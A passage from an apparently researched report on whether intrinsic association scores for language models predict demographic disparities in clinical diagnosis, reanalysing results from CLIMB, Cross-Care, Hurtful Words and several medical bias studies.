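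If the pre-training text matters most, counts from that text should predict the models' rankings. Chen et al. found only partial agreement. They write in their introduction that differences in the text "align with these logits, irrespective of model size and architecture", but they describe the agreement on the top-ranked racial group as "generally poor", and larger models tended to follow the counts less closely than smaller ones. Pacific Islanders came last in both the counts and the models' rankings, but the counts put Indigenous people second from last for 86 of the 89 diseases, whereas Pythia and Mamba put Hispanic people there for almost all of them. Pythia and Mamba mostly matched the counts better than US prevalence, especially for gender. The training text clearly has some influence, but a developer couldn't infer a model's associations from the counts.

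### What a developer could do with these scores

Developers could look for gaps in the training text before training starts by counting how often diseases are mentioned near words for each group. Raw counts are a poor guide because they mostly reflect how often people write about a group at all. White people had the highest count of any racial group for 87 of the 89 diseases. Comparing diseases within a group avoids this problem. The Pile has 2.3 mentions of hypertension for every mention of asthma near words for white people, but only 1.5 near words for Indigenous people. The US prevalence ratios are much closer, at 3.2 and 2.9. A developer might respond by adding text about hypertension in Indigenous patients, but it is uncertain whether that would change the model, because the rankings followed the counts only loosely.

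A safer use is to compare versions of the same model. The 89 diseases, nine groups and ten templates produce 8,010 sentences per language, which a computer can score quickly and without patient records. If medical training makes a model rank non-binary patients first for nearly every disease in Spanish, something has gone wrong, and the developer can find out before anybody builds a product on the model. Developers can use the score this way even if it doesn't predict patient outcomes, because they only need to detect when a change that should have preserved or improved the rankings did neither.

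The same goes for language. Mistral 7B leaned slightly towards men when evaluated in English, but in French it ranked men first for every disease. A French hospital that relied on the English evaluation would miss this. The French result doesn't prove that the model diagnoses French women badly, but it is a good reason to run the clinical tests in French.

Choosing which pairs to test clinically, as in the invented example, requires more than Cross-Care provides. Chen et al. left the effects on clinical decisions to future work, so nobody can calculate a hit rate from their results. *CLIMB* is a more direct test because it scored both associations and clinical results. Prevalence may also be the wrong standard for some associations.

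### How an association could reach a clinical prediction

Developers usually trained older medical models for one task, such as telling malignant lung nodules from benign ones. If a model did worse for one group, the usual explanation was that the medical data included too few members of that group or described them inaccurately. Keeling (2023), in *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine*, argues that general-purpose language models complicate this explanation because much of their training text is unrelated to the clinical task.

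Keeling uses the example of predicting which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. A developer starts with a model such as BERT, pre-trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. The developer may train it further on medical text, and then uses it to convert each discharge summary into embeddings. A second model learns from past cases to predict readmission from these embeddings, so its input can include associations from Wikipedia. Models that write text, such as GPT-2, don't need a second model, and the associations can directly affect the wording of their answers.

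Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier flags hypertension when a note's embedding scores at least 0.60 along a direction it has learned to link with the disease. A man's note scores 0.62. The same note about a woman scores 0.57, because pre-training placed female words farther from hypertension, so the classifier flags the man but not the woman. If the note contained stronger evidence and scored 0.90 for the man, the same 0.05 drop would leave the woman at 0.85, and the classifier would flag both.

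An association learned in pre-training could plausibly affect a clinical classifier, but fine-tuning can prevent this. With enough labelled notes from women who have hypertension, the classifier can learn to offset the association. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada advised makers of medical devices to use data that represent the intended patients. But even a perfectly representative set of hospital notes may leave an association from pre-training in place, so developers who check only their clinical data could miss it.

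*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) offers some evidence that the choice of pre-training text affects clinical outputs. It compared how readily models trained on a health corpus of 89 billion tokens and models trained on general web text prescribed opioids to different groups. The models trained on health text overprescribed for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and for Middle Eastern or North African patients, and underprescribed for the elderly. Models trained on web text had different patterns. This supports the defenders' view that developers should examine training data. But the differences were "often unpredictable", so developers may not be able to foresee a clinical bias by examining the data.

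### Evidence that associations carry over into answers

*Bias after Prompting*, by researchers at Apple, reports much higher correlations than the sceptics' studies. The team used 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was". For the intrinsic score, they measured which occupation the model linked to the pronoun when it simply continued the text. For the downstream score, they put the same sentences into a multiple-choice prompt. For each score, they calculated how much more often the model picked an occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

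Within each of four models, the Pearson correlation between intrinsic and prompted scores was at least 0.94 across 40 occupations. It stayed at 0.90 or above in Llama 3 8B when the prompt contained up to 100 worked examples, and was at least 0.97 when that model reasoned step by step before answering. The team ran the prompted test five times, but the intrinsic scores did not vary between runs, so each model provides 40 independent points, not 200. That is still enough for a fairly precise estimate, since the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.94 is about 0.89 to 0.97.

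The team compared intrinsic scores for Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and found correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. This result is especially helpful to the defenders because a developer could have measured this type of bias in the raw model and known which occupations would still be skewed after instruction training.

Some of the other correlations are weaker evidence. The study reports a correlation of at least 0.98 for age bias, but this covers only two groups, old and not old, over five runs. Two tight clusters of points always produce a correlation near 1 or −1, so the result shows little more than that the bias had the same direction in both tests. For nationality, the correlation was as low as 0.42.

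A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a bias. In half of the sentences, the grammar or meaning makes clear who the pronoun refers to. Llama 3 8B's average bias on these sentences fell from 27.7 percentage points without a prompt to 5.6 with a prompt containing three worked examples, but on the ambiguous half it only fell from 46.0 to 45.9. This fits the sceptics' explanation that good evidence outweighs a weak cue about a group, and suggests that an association score is most informative when there is little evidence.

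The correlations of 0.94 and above support the within-model claim, but they do not show that a model with a worse intrinsic score is worse overall. The study's published averages allow a rough check of this second claim.

| Model | Average bias without a prompt | Average bias with three examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96 | 11.18 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46 | 27.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.06 | 29.15 |
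| Llama 3 8B | 36.87 | 25.72 |

Across the four models, the Pearson correlation is 0.85 and Kendall's tau is 0.33. With only four models, the 95% interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about −0.61 to above 0.99. The correlation also depends on Llama 3 70B, which had by far the lowest bias on both measures. Without it, the correlation is −0.26. The study's results for prompts with no examples are identical for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, probably by mistake, so the figures with three examples are a safer basis for comparison.

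The other main positive result comes from a prompted word association test. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran this test and a decision test on eight models and 21 stereotypes. In the decision test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then decides which person gets which role. For race, one example is assigning a Black and a white job candidate to an executive post and a secretarial one. The score is the share of decisions that go against the disadvantaged group, so 0.5 means no bias.

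Each test showed a significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The 2.68-fold rise in odds within GPT-4, described earlier, would raise a 50% chance of a discriminatory decision to 73%. Five of the stereotypes concerned health, including disability and mental illness, but the decisions were about matters such as jobs, not medical treatment.

The comparison between models again gives weaker support for intrinsic scores. The two smallest models did have the least bias on both tests. But association bias rose with model size, while decision bias seemed unrelated to it. A developer who ranked the eight models by association score would tend to place the largest last, without good evidence that their decisions were more biased.

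### Whether the two tests are too alike

Both positive studies matched their two tests closely, which avoids the mismatches that Katô and Miyao found but may inflate the correlations. The Apple study created its downstream task by adding a question to the intrinsic test's sentences. Bai and colleagues put both tests into one prompt and acknowledge that their decision task mirrors the association test, which may limit how well it represents real use.

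They also measured the same associations from embeddings, which partly separates content from format because it keeps the stereotypes but drops the prompts. The embedding scores correlated with the prompted scores at 0.36 across individual prompts, and at 0.72 after averaging by stereotype. They also predicted GPT-4's decisions, though less well than the prompted scores did, which suggests that the shared format doesn't fully explain the link between prompted scores and decisions. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the embedding scores, because GPT-4's own embeddings were unavailable and the team used separate OpenAI models instead. But prompted scores were also the better predictor for Llama 3 8B, an open model, where the embeddings came from the model itself.

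The surname study kept the group cue the same but changed the task much more, and found almost no correlation. The two results may be compatible, because the decisions differed in kind. Bai and colleagues had the model choose between two people given little information about either, while models in the surname study scored one well-documented applicant at a time. When Bai and colleagues switched to yes-or-no questions about one person, GPT-4's bias shrank. It endorsed science for female students 91% of the time and the humanities 100% of the time.

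Most diagnosis involves judging one patient at a time, whereas allocating the last intensive care bed or sorting an emergency queue means choosing between patients. The evidence for intrinsic scores applies best to choices between patients, particularly when little is known about each one, though applying it there still means extrapolating from workshops and drawing competitions.

None of this shows that associations cause the decisions. The Apple team says it makes no causal claim, although it recommends fixing bias in pre-trained models. That recommendation depends on debiasing experiments.

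### Intrinsic scores and medical performance

The link between intrinsic scores and task results is easier to show for knowledge than for bias. *Clinical analogy resolution performance for foundation language models* (2024) tested models on analogies built from the Unified Medical Language System, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them. Such a question might be "insulin is to diabetes as levothyroxine is to what?", where the answer is hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid. Large models did much better than small ones, and models specialised in medicine did better than general ones. Scores on the analogies correlated with results on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research papers.

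This is evidence that a test without a real clinical task can predict performance on another medical test. But the analogy test measured knowledge, not bias. It did not involve patient groups, so a model could solve every analogy and still miss more heart attacks in women than in men.

There is also reason to expect the correlation for knowledge but not for bias. Large models tend to do better than small ones on most tests of ability, so models of different sizes will usually rank similarly on any two such tests, even on different subjects. Bias measures don't seem to share a common factor like this. In Bai and colleagues' work, larger models had more association bias but not more decision bias.

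Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, provide similar evidence about training data. They found that models handled clinical jargon better when it appeared more often in pre-training text. Much of the jargon common in hospital notes was rare in that text, so a developer could add more text that contains it. They also found that a fair number of documents supported disputed medical claims, which models can repeat. Auditing training text therefore has some proven use for performance. Cross-Care's attempt to do the same for bias was less successful, since its models' rankings agreed no better with the training text for diseases mentioned often in it than for others.

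### Models that hide their probabilities

One objection is that many developers and hospitals can't compute scores like Cross-Care's. Chen et al. left out every model available only through a company's online service, because most such services don't reveal the logits needed to compute the scores. Most of the strongest models are available only this way.

Prompted tests need only a model's answers, so they also work on closed models. Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including four closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models refused about 20% of the decision tasks but none of the word association tasks, so safety training did not block the word association test.

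The wording of a prompt can still distort a model's bias score, since the score depends partly on whether the wording lets the model decline to answer, as the surname study showed. Prompted tests also do less to guide repair. An outsider such as a hospital that finds a skewed association in a closed model can't inspect the training text or retrain the model, which only the company can do. The hospital can report the fault, change its instructions to the model, or test the model more carefully on the affected patients.

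Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to real patient records in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*. From notes at a French university hospital, they chose 958 social history sections that recorded the patient's occupation and at least two other social facts, such as marital status, housing or smoking. They removed the grammatical signs of sex, for example by giving "former factory director" in both its masculine and feminine forms. Nine models then predicted each patient's sex on a scale from 1 (female) through 4 (uncertain) to 7 (male). The bias score is a kind of average distance from 4, with a sign for the direction, so it can range from −3 to 3.

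Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25 towards men, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.65. The three medically adapted models leaned the same way as the general models they came from, but slightly more strongly. Most models linked manual workers with men and clerical and service employees with women. Nine volunteers who did the same task on 100 of the records showed similar patterns, although four mostly stayed neutral.

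Ngo and colleagues argue that their results on intrinsic tests can provide useful insights for improving performance on medical tasks, in reply to Lum and colleagues and others who consider such tests unrelated to real tasks. But Ngo and colleagues did not measure performance on any medical task. Their only link to patient harm is one example, in which a model suggested menstrual problems for a patient whose record gave his sex as male. The study does not show that models with higher scores make this error more often.

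The score is also limited as a target for improvement because a model can score as more biased by reading a note correctly. When the team gave Qwen 2.5 7B a sample of 100 full notes, in which French grammar often reveals the patient's sex, its score rose from 0.97 to 2.34. Removing these grammatical cues solves the problem for a controlled test, but the test then measures what a model guesses when it isn't told the patient's sex, which hospital records nearly always state.

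## Whether intrinsic scores rank medical models correctly

The CLIMB benchmark, released in 2024, allows a direct test of whether intrinsic scores rank medical models correctly. Zhang and colleagues used it to score the associations and diagnoses of 13 open models from the Mistral and Llama families, four of them medically adapted. They report the two sets of results in separate tables and don't calculate how closely the two agree. The published figures are detailed enough to make that comparison, and they give no sign that models with weaker associations are fairer or better at diagnosis.

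### How CLIMB produces its two scores

To measure associations, CLIMB prompts a model with a diagnosis followed by the words "is related to the name:" and records the probability that each of 40 first names comes next. The names come from New York City's records of popular baby names, with five for each of eight groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian women and men). Zhang and colleagues used names because a model might answer more cautiously if given an explicit label such as "Black".

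The association score s(d, g) is the average probability of group g's names after diagnosis d. CLIMB combines the scores for one diagnosis into a single number:

AssocMAD(d) = average over all groups g of |s(d, g) − μ(d)| ÷ μ(d)

Here μ(d) is the mean of the association scores across the groups, and MAD is the mean absolute deviation. Any particular name has a tiny probability, so dividing by μ(d) puts the result on a usable scale. In an invented example, female names have an average probability of 0.006 after "asthma" and male names 0.010. The mean is 0.008, each group is 0.002 away from it, and the score is 0.002/0.008 = 0.25. Equal probabilities would give 0. The score reaches its maximum, 1 for two groups and 1.75 for eight, when the model assigns all the probability to one group.

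Zhang and colleagues excluded diagnosis codes that apply to only one sex, then averaged this score over the rest of the standard US catalogue, whose most detailed level has 94,739 codes. They also calculated separate versions for sex and for ethnicity.

The clinical test used 199 records of admissions to a Boston hospital, all for white men whose insurance was neither Medicare nor Medicaid. The model listed as many diagnoses as it could from each record, which gave its baseline recall. The team then ran a patient swap test on sex, ethnic group and insurance.

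Recall fell in 11 of the 13 models after the change of sex. Part of that fall could be legitimate, since 47 of the records included a diagnosis that only one sex can have. The other 152 records, labeled sex-neutral in the paper, are a cleaner test of bias. But all the notes describe men, so the test can't measure a recall gap between real women and men.

### AssocMAD compared with recall

The table lists the models from lowest to highest sex AssocMAD. The recall change is the difference in recall on the sex-neutral records, in percentage points, when the patient's stated sex is switched from male to female.

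| Model | Sex AssocMAD | Overall AssocMAD | Recall change | Baseline recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron 7B (medical) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| Mistral v0.2 7B | 0.14 | 0.20 | −2.83 | 34.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.17 | 0.36 | −0.91 | 34.25 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.19 | 0.29 | −3.93 | 23.16 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B (medical) | 0.19 | 0.55 | −5.00 | 5.15 |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 0.21 | 0.32 | −4.23 | 20.34 |
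| Llama 2 70B | 0.22 | 0.45 | −0.29 | 31.02 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 47.80 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 0.32 | 0.41 | −1.16 | 32.41 |
| Mistral v0.1 46.7B | 0.36 | 0.54 | −0.14 | 34.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.77 | −0.45 | 26.54 |
| Asclepius 7B (medical) | 0.39 | 0.67 | −2.24 | 3.35 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.53 | 0.97 | −0.73 | 28.66 |

The four largest recall changes are all in the first six rows, and the smallest belongs to the model with the fourth-highest sex AssocMAD. If AssocMAD ranked the models correctly, the changes would get larger towards the bottom.

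AssocMAD is no better at predicting performance. Meditron and Mistral v0.2 share the lowest overall score, 0.20, but Mistral finds 34% of the recorded diagnoses and Meditron finds 1.4%. A hospital that chose by AssocMAD alone could end up with Meditron. Llama 3 70B finds by far the largest share of diagnoses, but seven models have a lower AssocMAD.

The Spearman correlations below were calculated for this report from CLIMB's tables. Their 95% intervals use the Fisher method described earlier, which makes them slightly too narrow for ranked data. Recall changes are measured by size, ignoring direction. The ethnicity figure is the average change when a patient's ethnicity is changed from white to Black, Hispanic or Asian.

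| What the calculation compares | All 13 models | Without the three weakest models |
|---|---|---|
| Sex AssocMAD and recall change after swapping sex | −0.36 (−0.76 to 0.24) | −0.55 (−0.88 to 0.12) |
| Ethnicity AssocMAD and recall change after swapping ethnicity | −0.01 (−0.56 to 0.55) | −0.37 (−0.81 to 0.34) |
| Overall AssocMAD and baseline recall | −0.01 (−0.55 to 0.55) | 0.12 (−0.55 to 0.69) |

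The right-hand column leaves out Meditron, Asclepius and OpenBioLLM, which each found fewer than 6% of the diagnoses. A model with a recall of 1.38% can't lose more than 1.38 points, however biased it is. Any change of sex or ethnicity cut OpenBioLLM's recall by about 5 points, to almost zero, while a change of insurance raised it by more than a point. The model was probably unstable when the wording changed, rather than biased against women. Abdullah X found a milder effect of this kind in the surname study, where Qwen 3.7 Max gave applicants lower scores whenever any surname was visible.

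Measuring the change as a share of baseline recall makes little difference. The correlation for sex becomes −0.41 across all 13 models and stays at −0.55 for the remaining ten.

In 15 of the 45 possible pairs of those ten models, the model with the lower sex AssocMAD also had the smaller recall change. Using AssocMAD to pick the model with the smaller recall change would therefore have worked less often than picking at random.

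### What the comparison can and can't rule out

These results don't show that stronger associations make a model fairer. Both intervals for sex include zero, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the swap effects themselves were not statistically significant. They suggest that changing only a few words in a long record may not have been enough to produce a clear effect.

Noise of this kind could be hiding a modest positive link, but is less likely to be hiding a strong one. If half of the variation in the recall changes were noise, correcting for it would raise the upper end of the interval for all 13 models from 0.24 to about 0.34.

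A bigger problem is that the 13 models are not independent. They come from two families, and four of them are adaptations of others on the list or of close relatives, so the true intervals are wider than those in the table. The result also depends on the family. Sex AssocMAD ranks the three general Llama 2 models in the same order as their recall changes, but it correctly orders only one of the six possible pairs among the four general Mistral models. A benchmark with more Llama models and fewer Mistral ones might have produced a positive correlation.

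All 13 models are also old. The newest date from spring 2024, and hospitals buying a system now would choose among much more capable ones. The surname study tested recent models, but not on medical decisions.

The fault may also lie with AssocMAD and not with intrinsic measures in general. Like Cross-Care, CLIMB does not adjust for how probable each word was to begin with. Suppose a model makes male names three times as likely as female names after every diagnosis. Its sex AssocMAD is 0.5, which is higher than for 12 of the 13 models. Bayes' rule shows what such a uniform preference implies for diagnosis:

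P(d | male) ÷ P(d | female) = [P(male | d) ÷ P(female | d)] × [P(female) ÷ P(male)]

The first bracket on the right is 3 for every diagnosis. Male names are then three times as likely overall too, so the second bracket is 1/3 and the product is 1, which means that changing the patient's sex should not change the diagnosis. Language models don't have to follow Bayes' rule, but a score that counts a model's general tendency to favor male names as disease bias will predict its diagnoses poorly. This tendency seems to explain at least one of CLIMB's high scores, since Llama 2 7B rated male names as more likely even for almost every diagnosis that only women can have.

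The ranking also depends on which names are used. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with only the one, two, three or four most popular names per group and report that their main observations held, but some models' ranks changed a lot. Llama 2 7B had the fifth-lowest overall AssocMAD of the 13 models with two names per group (0.55) and the highest with three (0.87). A ranking that can change this much when one name per group is added would not reliably predict any clinical result, even if associations did affect diagnosis.

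### Whether AssocMAD can track changes to one model

Intrinsic scores might still be useful for comparing versions of the same model, even if they can't be used to compare different products. CLIMB's four medically adapted models allow a rough test of this.

The sex AssocMAD score reflected the small change in recall results between Mistral and BioMistral, the model derived from it. AssocMAD rose from 0.19 to 0.21, and the recall change grew from 3.93 to 4.23 points. AssocMAD rose by a similar amount between Llama 3 8B and OpenBioLLM, from 0.17 to 0.19, but the deterioration was much larger, with the recall change growing from 0.91 to 5.00 points and baseline recall dropping from 34% to 5%.

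The other two models, Asclepius and Meditron, are stronger evidence against relying on intrinsic scores. Asclepius had the same sex AssocMAD as Llama 2 7B and a lower overall score, but a recall change five times as large. Meditron's sex AssocMAD was less than a third of Llama 2 7B's, normally a sign of improvement, but its recall was only about a twentieth of Llama 2 7B's. These drops may partly reflect a difference in training, because CLIMB compares both models with a version of Llama 2 with extra training for conversation. Still, a developer who looked only at AssocMAD would have concluded that medical training had improved both models, even though neither could do the diagnosis task any more.

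### Rankings in other medical studies

Several medical studies measure associations by having a model invent patients. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 short cases for each of 18 diseases and compared the patients' race and gender with US figures. Writing teaching cases is a real task for a medical school, but it is an association test when used to predict how the model will diagnose patients.

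Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, applied this method to three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. The models invented patients with hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B, then diagnosed 19 teaching cases in which the team varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. Ernie's invented patients were the most skewed towards men. Men made up 79% of its hypertension cases, for example, compared with 42% in Chinese national data. But changing the patient's sex significantly altered Ernie's ranking of the correct diagnosis in only three of the 19 cases, compared with nine for Qwen and eight for Baichuan. A hospital that rejected Ernie because of its invented patients and chose one of the other two would therefore have had a model whose diagnoses were more sensitive to the patient's sex.

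Three models are a very small sample, and the number of significant results depends on how random a model's output is as well as how biased it is. Liu and colleagues left each model at its default temperature (0.85 for Qwen, 0.70 for Ernie and 0.30 for Baichuan). Small differences are easier to detect at Baichuan's low setting. But Ernie's temperature was lower than Qwen's, so temperature doesn't explain why Ernie had far fewer significant results than Qwen.

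In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should make no difference to the initial diagnosis. They removed all mention of sex and had four models guess "male" or "female". They then stated the sex and compared each model's five most likely diagnoses for the male and female versions. They measured the overlap between the two lists as the number of diagnoses on both, divided by the number of different diagnoses across the two.

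| Model | Guessed "female" | Distance from 50% | Overlap between male and female lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 20 points | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 14 points | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 11 points | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 9 points | 0.73 |

GPT-4o mini's guesses were the most skewed, and its diagnoses changed most with the patient's sex, so both measures rank it as the most biased model. They rank the other three models in opposite orders, so they agree on three of the six pairs and Kendall's tau is 0. When the models could decline to guess, GPT-4o mini declined every time, so a developer who allowed this would have found no bias in the model whose diagnoses changed most.

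These overlap figures probably exaggerate the effect of sex. A model's answers to the same prompt vary between runs, and GPT-4o mini's overlap fell from 0.76 to 0.50 as the team raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0. Without comparing two sets of answers for the same sex, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from chance. The study also didn't measure whether either list was right, only whether they differed.

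*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* is better suited to this question because its nine models differ in known ways. The team trained three model types (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) from scratch on each of three text collections: the health corpus HC4 and two general collections, SlimPajama and FineWeb. For a general bias test, the models completed the opening words of Wikipedia sentences about named people, and a classifier labelled the completions as positive, neutral or negative. The models trained on HC4 did well, showing no significant shift in tone for men or women compared with the original sentences and generally more neutrality about ethnic groups.

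The opioid test used exam questions about patients in pain. The team cut each question short, added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed", and measured the probability of nine opioid names with and without a mention of the patient's group. A group's score is the number of opioids that became significantly more likely minus the number that became significantly less likely, so it runs from −9 to 9. The models trained on HC4 had the most pronounced ethnic bias towards overprescription on this test, even though they had scored better than the others on the general test.

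The opioid test is close to an intrinsic measure, since it compares word probabilities and doesn't check whether the patient needed an opioid. The models were also much smaller than those in CLIMB, with 124 to 179 million parameters compared with about 7 billion for CLIMB's smallest. One of them continued a case of worsening chest pain by prescribing amoxicillin, an antibiotic. The team expects some of these sensitivities to shrink in larger models. The disagreement between the two tests is still a warning for developers who would use a general benchmark to choose medical training text.

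### Whether the two biases fall on the same patients

A score that ranks models badly could still predict the groups and diseases for which a single model will make errors. Testing this requires results broken down by group and disease, and the medical studies report only some of them.

Patient groups in the opioid study often have no counterpart in the Wikipedia test, which covers only Asian, African, European and Hispanic Americans. The test therefore could not have detected the overprescribing described earlier for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and for Middle Eastern or North African patients. The direction of the bias also depended on the type of model. When trained on FineWeb, GPT-2 made all nine opioids less likely for American Indian or Alaska Native patients, while Llama 3 made eight of them more likely.

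The Chinese models give a clearer test by group, and their results go against the within-model claim. Together, they invented too many male patients, and Baichuan never invented a patient from an ethnic minority. But where the patient's details affected whether the correct diagnosis was in the top three, the models were less likely to miss it in women and minority patients, with one exception in Baichuan. The insurance results don't support the claim either. Ernie and Baichuan invented too many uninsured hypertension patients, but the tendency to refer uninsured patients elsewhere, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a possible refusal to treat them, came mainly from Qwen. The study can't test the claim by disease, because its 19 cases involved complaints such as chest pain, headache and cough, not the three diseases in the invented cases.

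When GPT-4 invented patients, it often exaggerated real demographic differences in disease prevalence. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in Black people and in women, but 97% of the sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 invented were Black, and 81% were Black women. Zack and colleagues also tested GPT-4's diagnoses on 19 teaching cases from the collection that Liu and colleagues later used, changing only the patient's race and gender. The change significantly affected GPT-4's ranking of the correct diagnosis in seven cases. But GPT-4 did not consistently rank the correct disease higher for groups in which that disease is more common, which it should have done if the associations in its invented patients controlled its diagnoses. No group did worse across all the cases.

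One case shows how an association test might miss a serious error. A sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first every time when the patient was white, but in only 84% of runs for Black men and 64% each for Hispanic and Asian men. In the other runs for these men, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. It also ranked HIV and syphilis higher for all three groups than for white men. Yet when GPT-4 invented patients, it included too few Hispanic and Asian people for most diseases, and Zack and colleagues name only hepatitis B and tuberculosis as exceptions. A developer using the invented patients to decide what to test would have had little reason to check HIV or syphilis in Hispanic or Asian men. This evidence is only suggestive, because a group can be under-represented compared with US figures and still have a stronger link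 to a disease than white patients do.

Some of GPT-4's judgements also contradicted familiar stereotypes. It rated white men as more likely to be exaggerating their pain than Black, Hispanic or Asian patients of either sex. On a five-point scale, its ratings averaged 3.84 for white men and 2.24 for Black women. Other biases were more conventional. GPT-4 recommended advanced scans less often for Black patients than for white patients, and rated a cardiac stress test as highly important for 58% of women and 71% of men with identical symptoms. The invented cases involved no choice of scans or tests, so they could not have predicted the size of these gaps.

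The patients that newer models invent are even less representative. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer. The median over-representation of Black patients across the 18 diseases was 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4. Reasoning models do better on many medical benchmarks, so this is another sign that associations don't predict performance. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often mentioned that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group before it chose the patient, so it may have been writing a typical case instead of sampling from the population. A model that does this could still diagnose an atypical patient correctly. Docking and colleagues did not test diagnosis, and call for research on whether the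 skew affects clinical decisions.

The best medical evidence for the within-model claim is a cardiology study, *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o invent patients with each of 15 heart and blood vessel conditions. They then had it make diagnoses from 50 real hospital notes, each in a male and a female version, 100 times per version. Men were over-represented among the invented patients for 11 of the 15 conditions. GPT-4o's diagnostic accuracy differed significantly by gender for 11 of the 50 notes, and was worse for women in eight of those. The two results point in the same direction, unlike those for the Chinese models.

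The two measures also agree on heart attacks, the only condition for which the paper reports both for GPT-4o. Men made up 93% of the heart attack patients it invented, compared with about 61% of real ones, and it ranked the correct diagnosis lower for women in both heart attack notes that showed a significant difference. In one note, the average rank was 2.75 for women and 2.02 for men. In the other, it was 10.91 for women and 10.47 for men. GPT-4o listed only ten diagnoses, so it must usually have missed the heart attack in both sexes in that second note.

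The three notes on which GPT-4o did better for women all concerned blood clots in the lungs or deep veins. If the within-model claim is right, the patients GPT-4o invents with clots should include more women than those it invents with heart attacks. Krieger and colleagues did not compare the two sets of results condition by condition, so this prediction is untested.

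## Whether lowering intrinsic bias lowers clinical disparities

Even if a model's errors affect the patients its associations would predict, weakening those associations may not reduce the errors. Three studies tested whether it does on hospital data and found small or inconsistent improvements. The most encouraging results come from income, employment and credit decisions, but the gaps between groups in those decisions shrank far less than the intrinsic bias score did.

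### Adversarial debiasing in *Hurtful Words*

The model that Zhang and colleagues trained on intensive care notes for *Hurtful Words* began as SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers. They scored its associations before and after the extra training with

score = log(probability of a gendered word when the sentence names the condition ÷ prior probability of that word)

A score of 0 means that naming the condition does not change the word's probability. SciBERT's scores for male and female words differed significantly on two of the eight topics, heart disease and mental illness, and leaned towards women on both. After the training on notes, the model leaned towards men on seven topics. For diabetes, the score for female words fell from 0.251 to −0.865. If the scores use natural logarithms, naming diabetes multiplied the probability of female words by about 1.3 before the training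 on notes and by about 0.4 after it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to the notes, in which men were the majority of patients for most of these conditions. That can't be the full explanation, because the model also leaned towards men for mental illness, where women made up 51.6% of the patients.

The team then built classifiers for 57 clinical tasks. One task was to predict death in hospital. The other 56 were to identify 25 groups of diagnoses and three broader categories, such as any chronic disease, using either all of a patient's notes or only the first. The language model stayed frozen, so only the classifier on top of it was trained on the task data. Each classifier also received the patient's age and several illness severity scores.

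To debias the model, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training on notes with an *adversary*, a second network that learned to predict the patient's gender from the language model's embedding of the text. While the adversary learned, the method trained the language model to make gender harder to predict and to keep filling in missing words, so that it would stay useful. The team then rebuilt the 57 classifiers and counted the tasks with a significant difference between men and women.

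| Difference between men and women | Tasks before debiasing (higher for men) | Tasks after debiasing (higher for men) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 13 (8) | 9 (5) |
| Share of all patients flagged (parity) | 25 (9) | 25 (9) |
| Share of healthy patients correctly cleared (specificity) | 20 (16) | 20 (14) |

The drop from 13 recall gaps to nine is weak evidence of improvement. A gap can stop being significant after a tiny change in size, and these counts are not corrected for the number of tasks tested. Debiasing the model for language left the number of tasks with a significant recall gap between English speakers and others at seven, and with correction for multiple comparisons the number rose from one to five. Debiasing for ethnicity changed which patients the gaps favored. Black patients had a significant recall gap on five tasks before debiasing and did worse on four of them. Afterwards,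 they had one on seven tasks and did better on five.

The method didn't remove gender from the model, so the experiment can't show whether removing it would help patients. A new classifier trained to predict gender from the debiased embeddings had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 before debiasing. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen woman and man in the right order, so a classifier with no information about gender would score 0.5.

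The parity results support the same conclusion, since the number of parity gaps didn't change. If the embeddings had contained no information about gender, the classifiers would have flagged nearly equal shares of men and women, apart from any differences due to age and severity.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that their adversary was too small for a model as large as BERT. Information about gender may also have reached the clinical classifiers through layers the adversary didn't act on, because the classifiers used the model's last four layers and the adversary worked only on the embedding from the last one. The team reports no association scores for the debiased model, so it is unclear whether debiasing weakened the link between men and diabetes.

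### Debiased word embeddings and hospital predictions

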